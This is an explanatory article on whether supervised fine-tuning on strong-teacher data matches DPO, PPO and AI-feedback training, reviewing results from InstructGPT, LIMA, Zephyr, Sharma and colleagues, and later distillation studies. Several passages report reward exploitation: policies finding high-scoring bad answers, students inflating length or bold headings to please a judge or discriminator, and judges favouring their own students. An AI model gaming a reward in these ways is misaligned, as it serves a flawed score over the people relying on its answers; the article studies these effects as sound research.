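# When supervised fine-tuning on high-quality data matches or beats on-policy preference training and AI feedback

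## What do the competing training methods do?

Post-training turns a pretrained language model into a usable assistant. In pretraining, developers train a neural network on a very large body of text until it predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) well from the tokens before it. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training adapts it through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates good answers, or through preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from judgements of answers, often answers it generated itself. Researchers disagree about how much the judgements add once the imitated answers are good. This matters in practice because learning from judgements usually requires more training runs, more models in memory and more sampling.

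The classic sequence has three steps, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes for statisticians. Developers first run SFT on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers to imitate. They then collect comparisons between answers and fit a reward model, which scores any answer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to move the language model towards answers that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people judge the comparisons, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a language model does. Current systems use more steps. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes pipelines that mix demonstrations, preference optimisation, reinforcement learning, automatic checkers and late transfer from a teacher model.

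All these methods change the same object. For a prompt $x$, a language model gives every possible answer $y$ a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy. The policy's support, in the loose sense common in this literature, is the set of answers likely enough to appear when we sample from the policy.

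One prompt with two answers can show what each method does. Liu and colleagues use a prompt from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, that asks who the president of South Africa is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. In the usual notation, the preferred answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. The two answers and their label form a preference pair.

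### Imitation

SFT needs only the Ramaphosa answer. It minimises the negative log-probability of the demonstrations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The loss is the sum of each token's contribution. If the model gives the token "Cyril" a probability of 0.5 at the point where it should appear, that token contributes 0.69; at a probability of 0.9, it contributes 0.11. Training pushes up the probability of every token in the demonstration. The calculation doesn't include the Zuma answer. Its probability will probably fall, because probabilities sum to one and the Ramaphosa answer now takes a larger share, but the loss doesn't single it out from the many other possible answers.

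A person or another model can write the demonstration. When a stronger model writes it, the procedure is a form of distillation, in which the model being trained (the student) learns to imitate the stronger model (the teacher).

### Scores and reinforcement learning

Learning from the pair requires some account of how preferences arise. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each answer has a hidden quality $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one answer depends on the difference:

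$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the Ramaphosa answer has a quality of 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The gap is 1, and the model predicts that annotators will choose Ramaphosa 73% of the time. Qualities of 101.5 and 100.5 would predict exactly the same, so comparisons can only ever reveal differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues point out. To build a reward model $r_\phi$, developers usually take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and minimise

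$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

which is small when the model scores preferred answers well above rejected ones.

The policy should then produce answers with high scores. Maximising the score alone is dangerous, because the reward model is an imperfect fit to limited data and a policy that strays far from that data can find answers that score well and are bad. The usual objective therefore charges for distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model:

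$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. In this direction, it is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. A larger coefficient $\beta$ penalizes this divergence more heavily.

This objective has an exact solution on paper, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as their starting point:

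$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Imagine that the reference policy knows only the two answers and gives Ramaphosa 40% and Zuma 60%. With a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the odds in favour of Ramaphosa grow by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and the optimal policy gives that answer 83%. With $\beta = 2$ it gives 52%. The formula also multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, so an answer that the reference policy would practically never write stays rare unless its reward is enormous.

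Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ directly because it is a sum over all possible answers. The traditional way around this is a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training subtracts the KL penalty from the score. PPO then raises the answer's probability if the result is higher than expected and lowers it if not, while limiting how far each update can change the policy. Newer systems often use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the separate network that PPO uses to estimate the expected result and instead compares several answers to the same prompt (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*).

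SFT and reinforcement learning are mathematically closer than this description suggests. Jiang and colleagues show that the SFT update equals a reinforcement learning update whose reward is zero unless the sampled answer exactly matches the demonstration. When it does match, the reward is larger the less probable the demonstration was.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on preference pairs with neither a reward model nor sampling during training. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), turns the exact solution around. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

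$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ leaves a loss that one can compute from the two answers' probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\right], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

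The loss compares the ratio of each answer's current probability to its probability at the start of training, and it falls as the preferred answer's ratio rises relative to the rejected answer's. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the Ramaphosa answer and halving that of the Zuma answer lowers the loss to 0.63. Halving the probability of the Ramaphosa answer and cutting that of the Zuma answer to an eighth of its starting value lowers the loss by the same amount, so the DPO loss can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely.

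The gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the parameters, has one part that raises $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and another that lowers $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. Both are multiplied by a weight that is large when the policy's implied ranking of the pair is wrong and shrinks as the ranking improves. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weight.

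DPO spread quickly, mostly for practical reasons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits it with making experiments more accessible, because it takes less compute than the older pipeline and is easier to implement. So much of the evidence in the dispute over SFT concerns DPO, including evidence from papers that call their method RLHF or RLAIF.

### Three choices behind every comparison

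A statement such as "DPO beats SFT" can obscure several differences between the methods: who wrote the training answers, which loss was used, and what information the feedback contains.

On-policy answers are sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy answers come from any other source, such as people, a teacher model, or an older version of the same model. Both South African answers are off-policy for any model other than the two that wrote them. Zhao and colleagues distinguish this from whether training is offline, with a dataset fixed in advance, or online, with a dataset that keeps growing. On-policy data usually goes with online training, but not always. For example, Rafailov and colleagues intended DPO for pairs sampled from the SFT model. Those pairs are on-policy at the first step and become less so with each update, although the dataset never changes.

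The methods differ in whether their loss contains a negative gradient, the part of an update that explicitly pushes down the probability of bad answers. DPO has one in the term for the rejected answer, $y_l$. PPO has one too, though it is less visible. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that reinforcement learning normalises its rewards, so below-average answers get a negative weight. SFT has none, because it only raises the probability of the answers it sees.

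The methods also differ in the information they give the model. A demonstration provides a whole answer, which may contain facts or habits the model lacks. A preference label indicates only which of two existing answers is better, which is at most one bit. A score can rank many answers to the same prompt and show how much they differ, but it cannot supply a better one. Loss and information are partly entangled, because running SFT on only the preferred answer in each pair removes both the negative gradient and the rejected answers.

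Tajwar and colleagues sorted the main methods by whether they sample from the policy and whether they have a negative gradient. The comparison of five common methods below adds the type of information as a third criterion.

| Method | Source of the answers | Loss | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or a teacher (off-policy) | Likelihood only | Demonstrations |
| Filtered imitation | The policy, sampled in rounds (on-policy) | Likelihood only | Scores, used to select answers |
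| Offline DPO | A fixed set of pairs (off-policy) | With negative gradient | Preferences |
| Online DPO | The current policy (on-policy) | With negative gradient | Preferences from a judge or reward model |
| PPO | The current policy (on-policy) | With negative gradient | Scores from a reward model |

Of the methods in the table, filtered imitation shows most clearly that the training loss and who writes the answers are separate choices. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and ordinary SFT runs on the best. If the model wrote ten answers to the South African question and three named Ramaphosa, training would imitate those three and ignore the other seven.

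Online DPO applies the DPO loss to newly generated pairs of answers. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a version in which the current model writes two answers at every training step and a second language model picks the better one. Other researchers use the name more loosely. In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) sample five answers per prompt in a single large batch, use a small reward model to choose the best and the worst, and then train on that batch, so the model learns from answers written by a slightly older version of itself.

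### What the benchmarks measure

Most of the experiments score their models on four public benchmarks. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares the tested model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, and the score is how often the tested model wins. Arena-Hard works the same way on 500 difficult prompts, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected from a website where people vote between anonymous chatbots. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. The OpenLLM average is the mean score on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests with known answers, such as MMLU, and uses no judge.

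AlpacaEval scores from different years are not comparable because the baseline changed. Early papers used text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model, and commonly reported win rates of 90%, while later ones used GPT-4 Turbo, which is far harder to beat. The judge model is also biased toward long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised one GPT-4 model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% just by asking for detailed instead of concise answers. When they used a regression to estimate the win rate at equal length, the range narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Papers report this corrected figure as the length-controlled win rate.

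In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 as a judge agreed with people in over 80% of the cases examined, about as often as people agreed with each other. It also gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, although there were too few data to prove a bias. This possible bias matters for experiments on AI feedback because the same model can fill three roles. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) calls these the teacher, which writes demonstrations; the critic, which labels preferences for training; and the evaluator, which judges the final result. A model trained on GPT-4's demonstrations may have an advantage when GPT-4 grades it that it would not have with human readers.

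### How the dispute arose

The dispute grew out of three projects from 2022 and 2023. Their models are long out of date, but their results set the expectations that later experiments tested.

The case for RLHF came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's adaptation of its GPT-3 model. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors. They used roughly 13,000 prompts for SFT, another 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each reward-model prompt. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. In the comparison most relevant to the dispute, InstructGPT won 73% of the time against a 175-billion-parameter model that had only imitated the contractors' demonstrations.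 This large gain does not isolate the value of reinforcement learning, because InstructGPT was also trained on many more prompts and on human rankings that the SFT model never saw.

A year later Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the opposite case in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples with the plain SFT loss. They took 750 of the examples from web communities such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and drew the last 50 from an existing collection of tasks. On 300 test prompts, human raters judged LIMA's answers as good as or better than those of OpenAI's RLHF-trained DaVinci003 65% of the time, and as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. To explain these results, they proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with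 people. They called this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis.

LIMA's comparison with DaVinci003 doesn't show what RLHF would have added to LIMA itself, because the two models started from different base models. LIMA's evidence on data quality is cleaner. A smaller LLaMA model trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples filtered for quality and style scored half a point higher on a six-point helpfulness scale than the same model trained on 2,000 unfiltered examples.

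Open models trained on AI feedback then seemed to settle the question in favour of preference training. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) built the best known of these, Zephyr, from Mistral 7B, a small open base model. They ran SFT on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, then DPO on 64,000 prompts for which GPT-4 had scored four answers each. The final model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, against 6.86 for Llama2-Chat, a model ten times larger that Meta had trained with human feedback.

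Their paper also contains one of the first tests of the individual steps, with one pass over each dataset. SFT alone scored 6.64 on MT-Bench and won 85.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons. Adding DPO raised the scores to 7.00 and 86.1%. Adding more SFT instead of DPO, using the top-scored answers from the same feedback data, lowered them to 6.19 and 78.5%. DPO without any SFT scored only 4.76 and 30.8%, partly because the model never learned the chat format. Tunstall and colleagues concluded that preference learning was critical. However, the AlpacaEval gain is smaller than its margin of error of about 1.2 points, so only the MT-Bench gain supports that conclusion. The demonstrations also came from GPT-3.5, while the preference labels came from the stronger GPT-4, so the feedback may only have been making up for weak demonstrations, as Sharma and colleagues found in similar pipelines.

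## Do the gains from AI feedback survive when the demonstrations come from an equally strong model?

Many open models of 2023 followed Zephyr in training first on demonstrations from GPT-3.5 and then on preference judgements from GPT-4. In February 2024, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 write the demonstrations too, to test whether the second stage did more than make up for the weaker teacher in the first.

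### The experiment

The prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT and shared online. Keeping only the single-turn conversations left about 46,000 prompts, each with an answer from GPT-3.5. The early 2023 versions of GPT-4 and Claude then answered the same prompts, which gave three sets of demonstrations that differed only in the teacher. The students were base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

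The imitation arm used SFT on all the prompts to train a student, while the feedback arm used SFT on 10% of them and then DPO on the other 90%. The split was uneven because SFT on a tenth of the demonstrations had worked almost as well as SFT on all of them in a preliminary test with Llama 7B. The feedback arm therefore lost little by using fewer demonstrations.

For every DPO prompt, Sharma and colleagues paired the teacher's answer with one sampled from the SFT model, and the critic (GPT-4 or Claude) chose the better one. Researchers more often sample both answers from the SFT model. Sharma and colleagues used mixed pairs because they found that these produced better models, and they wanted to test feedback under favourable conditions. They ran DPO for three passes over the data with $\beta = 0.05$.

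The results are win rates on the original AlpacaEval, the version with the weaker baseline. The critic and the evaluator were always the same model, using the same prompt. The models trained with AI feedback were therefore trained on the same kind of judgement that was later used to evaluate them.

### Three results

The main comparison used GPT-4 as the critic and evaluator.

| Demonstrations | Feedback | Outcome on AlpacaEval |
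|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all prompts | None | The baseline |
| GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, other 90% | Over 10 points above the baseline for most students |
| GPT-4, all prompts | None | Matches or beats GPT-3.5 demonstrations plus GPT-4 feedback for every student |
| GPT-4, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, other 90% | Little or no better than GPT-4 demonstrations alone |

Llama 7B was the exception to the 10-point gain, improving only modestly with GPT-4's feedback. The pattern was similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. When Claude provided both the demonstrations and the feedback for Llama 7B, the model trained with feedback even scored below the one trained only on the demonstrations.

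Sharma and colleagues call the success of imitation surprising because the feedback arm optimised something much closer to the final test. It is less surprising given how much more information the imitation arm received from GPT-4. That arm was trained on 46,000 complete answers. The feedback arm received labels for about 41,000 prompts, which at one bit each at most come to about five kilobytes, and a student in that arm trained on GPT-3.5's answers never saw a sentence written by GPT-4.

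The fourth row of the table has a similar explanation. Each pair contained one answer from GPT-4 and one from a much smaller student, and GPT-4 was the judge. If GPT-4 chose its own answer 99% of the time (the true rate may well be lower), each label would carry about 0.08 bits of information. The labels would mostly confirm that GPT-4 writes better than the student, which was already known. DPO could still add the negative gradient on the student's own answer.

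In this last comparison, the imitation arm also had ten times as many demonstrations as the feedback arm, so the experiment compares feedback with further imitation on the same prompts. It doesn't test feedback after SFT on the full set. The flat curve for Llama 7B suggests that using the full set would make little difference, but that curve covers only one student model.

### Two explanations

Sharma and colleagues first suggest that some base models respond poorly to preference training, regardless of the data. Llama 7B had gained little from feedback, possibly because its sampled answers were weak. To check, they trained Llama 7B on the preference pairs made with Mistral 7B's answers, and Mistral 7B on the pairs made with Llama 7B's. The win rates below each have a standard error of 1.6 to 1.8 points.

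| Source of the sampled answers | Llama 7B as student | Mistral 7B as student |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0 | 68.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.6 | 71.1 |

Switching the student model changed the score by 23.5 points, while switching the data changed either student's score by 2.6 points, barely more than the noise. The paper concludes that the result depends heavily on the base model, perhaps on how well its internal representations already separate good answers from bad ones.

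The table supports a weaker conclusion than that. The 23.5 points include whatever lead Mistral 7B already had before DPO, so they don't measure how differently the two students respond to feedback. If the pairs were built the usual way, one of the two answers in each pair was the same GPT-3.5 answer in both datasets, so the swap changed less than it appears to. But Llama 7B gained almost nothing even with better samples, which is evidence against the simple explanation that it struggled because it lacked them.

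The other explanation is about the quality of the student's answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate it with a bandit, a problem in which a policy makes a single choice and receives a reward. The 100 possible actions stand for answers and have a fixed order from worst to best. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. One policy imitates 500,000 actions sampled from the teacher. To obtain the other policy, the researchers sample 500,000 pairs of actions from the student, label them with the true reward, fit a reward model to the labels and exactly calculate the optimal policy for $\beta = 0.1$.

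Preference training improves the student but leaves it well below the policy that imitates the teacher, because the student's pairs contain hardly any excellent actions to reinforce. Lowering $\beta$ would let the policy move further, but the learned reward is unreliable for actions the student rarely tried, and the policy would begin to exploit the reward's errors.

### A case with four answers

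A smaller version can be worked out by hand. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, worth 0, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0. Ideal preference training multiplies the student's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the four factors are

$$e^{0} = 1, \qquad e^{3} \approx 20, \qquad e^{8} \approx 2{,}981, \qquad e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$$

Suppose one student gives the four answers with probabilities of 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 and 0, for an average value of 0.175. After multiplication, the weights are 0.5, 9.0, 149 and 0, so the third answer has 94% of the probability and the average value rises to about 0.77. A second student never gives the third answer. Its probabilities are 0.55, 0.45, 0 and 0, and its average value starts nearly as high, at 0.135. After multiplication, its nonzero weights are 0.55 and 9.0, and its average value reaches only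 about 0.28.

| Policy | Before preference training | After ideal preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Student that sometimes finds the 0.8 answer | 0.175 | 0.77 |
| Student that never finds it | 0.135 | 0.28 |
| Perfect imitation of a weaker teacher (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Perfect imitation of a strong teacher (0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.81 | 0.96 |

Imitating the strong teacher yields a value of 0.81, more than either student can reach through feedback. Even with $\beta$ close to zero, the first student could approach only 0.8 and the second only 0.3, the values of the best answers they ever give. Imitating the weaker teacher yields 0.59, so the first student does better with feedback on its own answers, while the second still does better by imitating. The better method depends on how good the demonstrations are compared with the best answers the student ever gives.

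In practice, sampling determines the boundary of that support. If the second student gave the 0.8 answer once in a thousand attempts, ideal training would take it to about 0.41. But the answer would appear in roughly one of every 500 pairs, so with one pair per prompt it would usually never reach the critic.

The right-hand column for the two teachers shows a limit of this explanation. By the arithmetic, feedback should raise the value from 0.81 to 0.96 after the student imitates the strong teacher, but Sharma and colleagues found almost no gain in the corresponding experiment. The bandit explains why GPT-4's demonstrations beat its feedback, but not why feedback fails to improve a student that already imitates GPT-4.

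That failure has two likely causes. First, ideal training assumes a critic that can tell the 0.8 answer from the 1.0 answer, which is hard for real critics. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024), GPT-4's preferences became less consistent as the two answers came closer in quality. Second, the real experiment always compared a teacher's answer with a student's, whereas the bandit compares the student's actions with each other. A student that has learned to write both the 0.8 and the 1.0 answer needs comparisons between those two, which teacher-student pairs rarely supply.

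A later experiment in mathematics gives some support to the main idea behind the bandit. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (November 2026) trains several small students on the same correct solutions from a teacher, using either plain SFT or DPO, which also uses incorrect solutions as the rejected answers. DPO matched or beat SFT for most students on MATH500, a set of competition problems, but it left Gemma-2-2B's accuracy near that of the untrained model.

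The failures were associated with low support, measured as the average log-probability that the student gave to the correct solutions before training. A round of SFT before DPO prevented the failures in the low-support students. For three students with higher support, the added SFT changed accuracy by at most three points in either direction. This is consistent with the four-answer case, in which imitation first has to raise the probability of the good answers.

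### Offline pairs and on-policy training

Sharma and colleagues used offline DPO, which they called RLAIF in the first version of their paper. The students didn't generate new answers as they improved, so those experiments couldn't show whether reinforcement learning in the strict sense would have done better. The final version, published at NeurIPS later in 2024, uses the broader name "learning from AI feedback" and adds a small test with PPO.

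Sharma and colleagues tested PPO on Mistral 7B after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. They fitted a reward model to the same GPT-4 labels that DPO had used, and it agreed with GPT-4 on 84% of held-out pairs. To save memory, they ran PPO with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The five PPO settings they tried changed the win rate by between −0.9 and +3.4 points, while DPO had added 14.4 points from the same starting model.

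They report that PPO fell short of SFT on GPT-4's answers by about 20 points, and they take this as agreement with their main finding. But the result is weak evidence about on-policy training in general. They suspect that a limited computing budget hurt PPO's performance, and since PPO achieved less than a quarter of DPO's gain, it was probably not tested at its best. The test also began with GPT-3.5's demonstrations, so it left open whether on-policy reinforcement learning from GPT-4's judgements would improve a student that had already imitated GPT-4.

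### Does the critic have to be stronger than the teacher?

Sharma and colleagues concluded that AI feedback clearly beats SFT only when the base model is strong enough and the critic is more capable than the teacher. Later experiments confirm that the quality of the demonstrations matters, but contradict the idea that feedback needs a stronger critic to be useful.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained a model on answers that were all worse than what it could write itself. They took UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and removed every answer by a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in public voting. They then trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks, on what remained. SFT on the preferred answers lowered that average to 56.1, while DPO on the same answers, paired with even worse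 ones, raised it to 64.5.

In a second experiment, Geng and colleagues used no critic. The 8-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family answered the same 50,000 prompts, and the larger model's answers were always labeled as better. DPO on these pairs raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on the larger model's own answers lowered it to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

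These gains are tiny, but a larger test was more informative. To train Tülu 3, an open model, its developers collected answers from strong models of up to 72 billion parameters and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost of around $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and always labeled the larger model's answer as preferred. Starting from the same SFT model, they matched Tülu 3's performance on 11 benchmarks.

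So a student can learn from the difference between two mediocre answers, and treating the larger model's answer as the preferred one can be enough to label the pair. Geng and colleagues didn't compare this with SFT on answers from a much stronger teacher, the setting in which Sharma and colleagues found imitation sufficient. The two sets of results are compatible. A gap between teacher and critic explains the unusually large gains of 2023, but preference training can work without one.

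One of their smaller experiments also shows a limitation of the bandit model. They counted the bold section headings in answers by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which wrote 5.9 on average. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, far beyond anything in the data, until nearly every word became a heading. In the bandit, each action has a separate reward, so training can only redistribute probability among actions that the student already takes. A neural network can learn a general preference for more headings, which leads it to produce answers that it practically never wrote before. Preference training may therefore move the student outside its initial support, which can improve its answers or, as in this experiment, make them worse.

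A critic's strength also depends on more than the general ability that separates GPT-4 from GPT-3.5. Tao and Li trained OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model, on part of a dataset of human preferences and had it label the rest. Students trained with DPO on its labels matched or slightly exceeded students trained on the original human labels, according to a separate reward model. GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred each group's responses about half the time, though with only 100 prompts the comparison could easily have missed a ten-point difference. For a 1.3-billion-parameter student, OPT-125M's labels even worked better than labels from GPT-4, which was given only a written prompt. A critic has to predict the preferences in question, and training on a few thousand relevant examples can help more with that than general ability.

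*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a comparison of AI and human feedback on summarisation and dialogue, found that AI feedback could improve on an SFT baseline even when the labelling model was the same size as the policy. This result rules out the stronger reading of the claim by Sharma and colleagues, that feedback works only by passing down the abilities of a larger model. It doesn't refute the claim itself, which is about the gap between critic and teacher rather than between critic and student.

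### How much of the result belongs to the judge?

In each of the experiments by Sharma and colleagues where imitation did best, the same model wrote the demonstrations and graded the final answers. They worried mainly that the grading might favor the models trained on AI feedback, since those had learned from the evaluator's own preferences. Later measurements suggest that imitation benefits more.

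In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA-3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They used SFT to train a student on each model's answers, then had all three models judge the students. To measure leakage, they averaged the win rates that two judges gave a student, one of them the model that student was trained on, and calculated the percentage by which that model's rate exceeded the average. If GPT-4o gave its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gave the same student 40%, the average would be 50%, and GPT-4o's rate would be 10 points, or 20%, above it. The leakage score is the mean of these percentages for the two students being compared.

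When GPT-4o and Gemini judged students based on Mistral 7B, the leakage score after SFT was 23.6%, which corresponds to win rates of roughly 62% from a student's own teacher and 38% from the other judge. The score fell to 5.2% when the two models supplied only preference labels for DPO. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers. Much of the bias came from style and layout, and rewriting the answers to remove either one roughly halved the leakage between GPT and Gemini.

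This bias could have favoured the students trained on GPT-4's demonstrations over those trained on its feedback, because only the first group had learned GPT-4's style directly. Where the two groups did about equally well, a neutral judge might have preferred the feedback group. The size of the effect is hard to guess. Li and colleagues found almost no leakage between GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3, with scores of −0.1% and 1.7% for their two students. But in a separate check against human judgements, GPT-4's errors clearly favoured models trained on its own output.

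Scoring bias toward GPT-4's style is less likely to explain the finding that feedback adds nothing after GPT-4's demonstrations. Both groups of student models in that comparison had been trained on GPT-4's answers, so such a bias should raise both scores by similar amounts.

Length is a second problem, and it affects every row of the results. The original AlpacaEval didn't correct for its judge's preference for long answers, which Dubois and colleagues later measured. A critic with this preference would also label longer answers as better, DPO would train the student to write longer answers, and the same model would then score them higher in the final test. Students that imitate GPT-4 might gain in the same way if its answers are longer than GPT-3.5's. Win rates alone can't show how much of either gain comes from length. A convincing replication would use the length-controlled score and a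 judge from a different company than the teacher.

### Tests with a newer teacher

The closest tests since then have used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. They differ slightly from Sharma and colleagues' experiments because they involve no critic. All the information comes from the teacher's answers, and the methods differ only in the loss and in their use of the student's own samples. If SFT extracted everything useful from those answers, the other methods should show no improvement over it.

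Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), first gives the student model one pass of SFT. It then trains a second network, the discriminator, to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above the student's. The student writes new answers and is trained on them with GRPO, using the discriminator's scores as rewards, while the discriminator keeps learning from the student's latest answers. GAD is therefore on-policy reinforcement learning that uses no judgments from GPT-5-Chat.

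*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) samples one answer per prompt from the student before any training and treats it as the rejected answer, with GPT-5-Chat's as the preferred one. The student then goes through a short round of SFT, followed by offline DPO. The procedure took about four hours for a 7-billion-parameter student, compared with about 40 for GAD.

Both projects used GPT-4o as the evaluator. It gave points to the student's answer and to its own reference answer. The score is the student's percentage of the total points, so 50 means the student matched GPT-4o. On 500 held-out LMSYS prompts, GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7, and its answers averaged 329 tokens.

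| Student | Before training | SFT | GAD | SODA | Answer length, SFT | Answer length, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | – | 319 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 | 320 | 395 |

Students trained with SODA score 1.5 to 2.3 points higher than students trained with SFT on the same teacher's answers. The gain is larger than it looks on this scale, because if GPT-4o gives its own reference 9 out of 10, the smallest Qwen model's rise from 47.5 to 49.2 means going from about 8.1 to 8.7. On three other sets of instructions, which are less like the training prompts, SODA's lead over SFT was 1.3 to 3.4 points, and SFT sometimes made the students slightly worse than they were before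 training.

Length probably explains some of GAD's lead. The three Qwen students wrote answers 29 to 38% longer after GAD than after SFT and gained 1.4 to 1.6 points over SFT. The two Llama students' answers grew by 13 to 23%, and their scores rose by only 0.5 to 0.6 points. Five students are too few to prove a connection, but a judge that favours length would produce this pattern. When Chi and colleagues tried a discriminator that stopped learning, the student's answers soon grew to as many as 1,300 tokens because longer answers scored higher.

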